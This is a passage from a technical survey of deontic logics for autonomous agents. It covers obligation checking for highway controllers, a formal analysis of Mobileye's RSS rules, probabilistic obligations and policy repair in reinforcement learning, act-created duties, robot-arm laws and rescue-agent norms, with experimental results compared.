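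The logic also determines what an agent ought to do after a bad choice. In an example from the 2020 paper, a car can stay behind a slower one or overtake in the opposite lane, at the risk of a head-on crash. The car ought to stay behind. If it overtakes anyway, it then ought to get back into its lane, because the best remaining histories are those in which it does.

Duties don't always carry over from one moment to the next. Suppose somebody ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow, and doesn't go today. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that a duty to go tomorrow follows if staying at home today was an optimal choice. If it wasn't, the duty follows only when the values make a visit part of every optimal choice tomorrow. A designer who wants a missed duty to give rise to a later one has to choose the values accordingly.

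### Checking a highway controller

The program represents a car's controller as a network of states. Each transition has an action and a number, and a fixed rule turns the numbers along a path into the path's value. If the numbers are times to collision, for example, taking the minimum gives the closest call on that path. To find out whether the car has an obligation to see to it that p, the program does the following:

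1. For each action available now, it computes the best and worst values of the paths that begin with that action.
2. It discards any action whose best value is below another action's worst. The remaining actions are optimal.
3. It runs an ordinary model checker, which examines every possible behaviour of a system, to test whether p holds on all paths that begin with an optimal action.

A positive answer means that the car *has* the obligation. The car may still fail to meet it.

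Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried the program on a published controller for joining and leaving a highway. There are no collisions if every car uses this controller, yet the program found no obligation to avoid collisions in any state except the one where the car has given up on entering. Another driver can always run into the car, so none of its actions guarantees safety. The program did not even find an obligation to avoid a collision at the next step. The ensuring principle had the same problem when "ensure" meant "guarantee".

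They then changed the model so that a collision could happen only if the car refused to yield and the other driver was aggressive. When yielding had a high enough value, the car had an obligation to avoid a collision at the next step. With different values, refusing to yield was also optimal, so the car no longer had that obligation and was permitted to drive aggressively.

The values could also remove a permission that somebody might need. Suppose the car is an ambulance that must sometimes leave the highway early. When the values made steady, courteous cruising the only optimal action, the car was not permitted to leave early, even though no engineer had written a rule against it.

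### A safety standard that lets a car help cause an accident

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of six driving rules from Intel's Mobileye division, such as "do not hit someone from behind" and "right-of-way is given, not taken". The rules are meant to prevent all accidents if every car follows them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalised four of them and judged the other two too vague.

The right-of-way rule shows how easily a plausible formula goes wrong. In the first version, a car ought to see to it that either it doesn't proceed or everyone else has given it the right of way. If the car is sliding on a wet road and can't help proceeding, this formula implies that it ought to see to it that everyone else gives way, which it can't control. In the revised version, a car without the right of way ought not to proceed. The drivers as a group also have a duty to give somebody the right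 of way, since otherwise all the cars could wait forever.

Their main finding concerns accidents between other cars. Under RSS, a car is responsible only for avoiding accidents that involve itself. But a car that keeps braking for no reason can cause the driver behind to brake too, and a third car may then hit the second. Let a be such an accident, and let [c: a] mean that our car deliberately sees to it, although it could have avoided doing so. To refrain is then to see to it that one doesn't do this:

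[c: ¬[c: a]]

According to Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, RSS allows the car to refrain from refraining from guaranteeing the accident. In Horty's logic, that is equivalent to [c: a], which means that the car guarantees the accident. Each of the car's choices either guarantees the accident or doesn't, so a car that refrains from making a choice that doesn't guarantee it makes one that does. RSS therefore lets the car facilitate the accident.

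This conclusion doesn't need the double refraining, because permission in this logic is just the absence of a prohibition. If RSS contains no duty to refrain, the car is permitted to facilitate the accident. The formula also describes a car that guarantees the accident, whereas pointless braking usually only makes one more likely. One of the two omitted rules requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. If that rule covers accidents between other cars, it may close the gap. The finding is still useful to RSS's developers, who would have to say which reading they intend.

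### Expected utility, and repairing a learned policy

Dominance ignores probability, so a lift that jams once in a thousand trips counts the same as one that jams every other trip. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) uses expected utility instead. If the lift jams 1% of the time, its expected value is 0.99 × 8, or 7.92, which is more than the ramp can yield. The robot then ought to take the lift, and it ought to see to it that the medicine is on time with a probability of at least 0.99. If the lift jams half the time, its expected value is 4, and the robot ought to take the ramp.

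The logic is meant for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The program learns a policy, which determines what to do in each state. An obligation is now whatever every optimal policy brings about if the program follows it forever.

The first of the two algorithms verifies an obligation. It computes the optimal policy, deletes every action that the policy doesn't use, and checks the remaining model with a tool for probabilistic systems. If several policies are optimal, the algorithm picks one, so it can report an obligation that another optimal policy would breach. On a fairly large model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and over three million transitions, each of the listed checks took between 20 and 25 seconds on a laptop processor.

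The second algorithm repairs the policy with the highest reward. It calculates how a small change to each choice would affect the probability of meeting the obligation, then adjusts the policy step by step without changing the rewards.

Their main test is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital across a small, windy grid. Each move works as intended only 70% of the time. The shortest route goes past a playground, which the drone has to avoid with a probability of at least 0.75. They compared three ways of repairing the policy:

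| Policy | Chance of avoiding the playground | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward, no repair | near 0 | 142 |
| Best mixture of the highest-reward and safest policies | near 1 | about 110 |
| Improve safety and reward together at every step | near 1 | just under 110 |
| Improve safety when below 0.75, otherwise reward | about 0.75 | almost 120 |

The last method reduces the drone's utility by about 15%, less than the other methods do, because it provides no more safety than the threshold requires. That threshold needs justification, since a one-in-four chance of flying over the playground sounds high. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say the threshold should come from a risk analysis.

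Another experiment used 24 random grids in which the agent had to discover the rewards for itself. Collecting coins earned a reward, but the agent had a duty to avoid them with a probability above 0.75. During training, a "shield" blocked any action that would break the duty. The average probability of compliance rose towards the threshold and levelled off below it. When the agent learned only from rewards, the shield kept it from ever breaking the duty in training, but its policy would have complied less than 20% of the time without the shield.

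The two algorithms use "obligation" slightly differently. In the first, the drone's obligations come from its rewards, and by that definition it has no obligation to avoid the playground. The second takes that obligation from the design team. The repair doesn't change the rewards, so the repaired drone would avoid the playground even though the first algorithm would still find no obligation to do so.

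The logic also handles contrary-to-duty obligations. In one version, the drone ought to fly to a checkpoint where staff inspect its cargo. If the wind blows it north towards the playground, it ought to return to the start and try again. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas confirmed this by forcing the drone north and checking its obligations from there.

### How an act creates a duty

Many duties exist because somebody has done something, such as make a promise, so rewards are an unnatural source for them. Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, formalise actions that create duties, with legal contracts in mind. In their example, unlocking a door creates a duty that the door be locked again. Locking it ends that duty and creates a duty to notify the manager.

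The situation calculus identifies a situation with the series of actions that led to it. For each property that can change, one axiom lists what makes it true and what makes it false, and otherwise the property stays as it was. This solves the "frame problem" of having to state everything that an action leaves alone. Kalala and colleagues write an axiom of this kind for the arrows that lead to ideal alternatives. Its effect depends on the action:

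- An ordinary action, such as walking to the door, happens in the alternatives too. Nothing else about them changes.
- An action that creates a duty leaves only alternatives in which somebody has fulfilled it. After the door is unlocked, these are the situations where it is locked again.
- An action that fulfils a duty leaves only alternatives in which the required condition is false, so the condition is no longer obligatory.

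They prove that an act creates its associated duty and that the duty lasts until the condition is fulfilled. A program can check whether a duty holds after a long series of actions by working backwards, one action at a time, to the starting situation.

Under this kind of persistence, only fulfilment ends a duty, so a nurse couldn't cancel an order for medicine. Fulfilling a duty also has the unwelcome result of creating the opposite one. Once somebody has notified the manager, the condition "the manager has been notified" is false in every remaining alternative, so by the definition of O it is obligatory that the manager *not* have been notified. To avoid this, the axiom would have to leave some alternatives where the condition is true and some where it is false.

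In this system, an act can't create a duty about duties, because the formula an act makes obligatory can't contain the obligation operator. But the upholding principle, O(Op → p), could still hold without an act creating it. Kalala and colleagues assume that at the start every ideal alternative is ideal by its own standard, which is exactly the condition for that principle, and they argue that no action changes this.

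Their own door example seems to be a counterexample. After somebody unlocks the door, an ideal alternative is one in which somebody has just locked it. Locking it creates a duty to notify the manager, which nobody has fulfilled yet in that alternative, so the alternative isn't ideal by its own standard. This happens because the system has no deadlines and so can't distinguish a broken duty from one that is still pending.

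### Laws for a robot arm

Kalala and colleagues leave contrary-to-duty obligations to future work, but Waldner and colleagues include one in the laws for their cube-pushing robot arm. They write the laws in defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule holds unless a conflicting rule with higher priority applies. For example, the rule that a green sign permits the centre cell has priority over the rule that forbids it.

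The logic has an operator, ⊗, for compensating a breach. The formula b₁ ⊗ b₂ means that b₁ is obligatory and that, if b₁ turns out false, b₂ becomes obligatory. In this notation, the arm's law about the centre cell is:

stay out of the centre cell ⊗ leave the centre cell

This handles cases like Chisholm's, because the rule's author also specifies what is second best. A hospital could order "arrive on time ⊗ arrive ten minutes late ⊗ arrive an hour late", and a robot that missed its noon deadline would then have to hurry. The chain covers only the breaches its author foresaw, whereas a ranking of all outcomes would cover the rest.

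Waldner and colleagues compared three versions of the robot on 400 runs each. One ignores the law, and another puts law first. The third treats a violation as a cost, and will commit one if that brings the cube more than half a cell closer to its goal. The table shows how often each version reached the goal and how often it obeyed the rule about the centre cell, on two readings of that rule:

| Version | Reached the goal | Kept the whole cube out | Kept the cube's midpoint out |
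|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the law | 99.8% | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Law first | 66.2% | 65.5% | 94.8% |
| Violation as a cost | 95.8% | 44.8% | 55.7% |

The law-first robot treats its rules as strict when it plans, but it still broke this rule in about a third of the runs. Most of these failures came from perception errors. A version with perfect information about the cube's position obeyed the rule 93% of the time. Adding a four-centimetre safety margin around the cube raised the law-first robot's overall compliance from 64.7% to 88.7%. The robot also reached the goal more often with the margin.

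The last two columns describe the same runs. The rule "Keep the cube out of the centre cell" does not specify whether a corner of the cube in that cell counts as a violation, and the law-first robot looks either mediocre or very good depending on the answer. Waldner and colleagues suggest that each rule should come with the measurement its drafters intended. Otherwise an engineer chooses the measurement, and a legislator may never hear of it.

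They also changed the law in the middle of a run by adding a duty to return the cube to its starting cell. When the law changed, the cube was in the centre cell in 152 of the 400 runs. In 112 of these, the change revoked a permission for it to be there. The compensating duty got the cube out by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs. Any robot whose rules can change while it works needs a duty like this, because a change can put it in breach through no fault of its own.

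The legal reasoning took about 17 milliseconds per decision, while the planner spent 12.5 seconds on each action.

### Five rescue agents

Waldner and colleagues varied how much the law counted, while Muñoz-Avila and colleagues used rescue scenarios that differed in what else could compete with an order. Each scenario has one assigned victim and four others on a grid of 400 cells. Every victim has a deadline, and the rescue vehicle can carry two of them. Some cells are hazardous, and entering one violates a norm.

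The five agents differ in which of three things they do. The last column gives the share of 1,000 random scenarios in which they rescued the assigned victim when hazards did not slow them down:

| Agent | Makes detours for other victims | Avoids hazards | Protects the assigned rescue | Rescued the assigned victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | no | no | no | 100% |
| Utilitarian | yes | no | no | 63.3% |
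| Deontic | no | yes | no | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | yes | yes | no | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | yes | yes | yes | 81.1% |

The dutiful agent rescued 1.54 victims on average, against 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent, even though it could make only one detour per mission. When crossing a hazardous cell took six units of time instead of one, the amoral agent's success rate fell to 72.6%, while the deontic and dutiful agents stayed at about 81%. So avoiding hazards helped with the assigned rescue only when hazards slowed the agent, while protecting the assigned rescue helped in both conditions.

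The utilitarian agents do not look far ahead. They accept a detour if the situation just after picking up the extra victim scores higher than the present one, and carrying a victim immediately adds 50 points. A utilitarian agent that estimated the final number of rescues would probably turn down some of these detours too, so the experiment is better evidence for looking ahead than against utilitarianism.

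The amoral agent's perfect score also shows that a vehicle that entered hazardous cells could reach every assigned victim in time. The dutiful agent failed to save almost one in five because its hazard norm takes priority over saving a life, even when breaking the norm would take no extra time. A human rescuer might well decide otherwise, and the designers could have let saving a life override the norm by assigning the norm a weight.

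The agents' norms are preferences between states, not formulas about obligation.

### Constraints and maxims

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) does use formulas, and translates them into answer set programming. A program in this language consists of rules and constraints, and a solver looks for the sets of facts that satisfy them all. Gupta and colleagues turn Op into a constraint that rejects any set of facts without p. The constraint can't make p true, so p doesn't become a fact just because it is obligatory. The programmer can also name an exception that switches the constraint off. In Chisholm's case, the man's not going switches off his duty to go, and in the only solution left, he doesn't tell his neighbours he is coming.

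The translation loses some distinctions. O(q → p) and q → Op become the same constraint, which recalls Mally's Axiom III. An obligation in the "if" part of a rule becomes a plain fact, which can be dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, you must evacuate if you are obligated to wear a protective suit and the alarm sounds. The program treats the first condition as "you *are* wearing the suit". If someone has no suit and the program has switched off the duty to wear one, that person has no duty to leave when the alarm sounds.

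Gupta and colleagues set nested obligations aside, but their grammar permits the upholding principle. Their translation replaces the principle's inner Op with p, producing a constraint against p being both present and absent, which never rejects anything.

In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) has a program derive duties without a list of moral rules. Olson formalises Kant's test of whether one could will that one's maxim become a universal law. A maxim combines an act with a purpose, such as making a false promise to get money for travel. The program constructs a world in which everybody with that purpose performs that act. If the act would no longer achieve the purpose in that world, the maxim is impermissible. The false promise fails this test because nobody in that world would believe it.

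The program needs no built-in rule against lying, but somebody has to specify how people would react to universal lying. In Olson's logic, only maxims can be obligatory, and a purpose must be a statement without deontic operators. The program therefore can't represent somebody who acts because it is their duty, the motive that Kant valued most.

### How the systems compare

Only the logics of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas fully allow one obligation inside another, and this nesting adds very little. As in the intensive-care example, which also used Horty's logic, O[r: O[r: p]] is true whenever O[r: p] is. The robot's version of the upholding principle, O[r: (O[r: p] → [r: p])], is always true because every optimal choice fulfils any duty the robot has. Nesting could add more if the inner duty came later, but their published algorithms don't check such formulas.

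| System | Nested obligation | Strictness or weight | Is meeting the obligation proved, measured or assumed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance logic for cars | Yes, but the program can't check it yet | Weight, through the values of histories | Assumed. The program proves only that the obligation exists. |
| Expected-utility logic | Yes, but the program can't check it yet | Weight, through rewards, with a probability threshold for strictness | Proved for a given model and policy. Measured on the random grids. |
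| Situation calculus | Not in the duties that acts create | Strictness: a duty lasts until fulfilled | Assumed |
| Robot-arm laws | No | Both: priorities between rules, and a choice between banning and pricing violations | Measured |
| Rescue agents | No | Both: a strict hazard norm and weighted rescues | Measured |
| Answer set programming | Excluded, apart from one form that has no effect | Strictness, with named exceptions | Proved for the solver's solutions. Assumed for a real agent. |
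| Universal law logic | No | Strictness: a maxim passes or fails | Assumed. The proofs concern which maxims are permissible. |

An engineer can achieve much of the purpose of the hospital robot's standing duty by nesting probabilities in the expected-utility logic, rather than nesting one O inside another. The robot could be obligated to ensure, with a probability of at least 0.9, that whenever an order is in force, its chance of delivering is at least 0.95. A policy that let the battery run down before a delivery would fail this test. The formula treats "an order is in force" as an ordinary fact, so it protects only the duties that somebody has entered into the model as orders. If the robot also owes a patient an apology, the formula doesn't cover its chance of making one.
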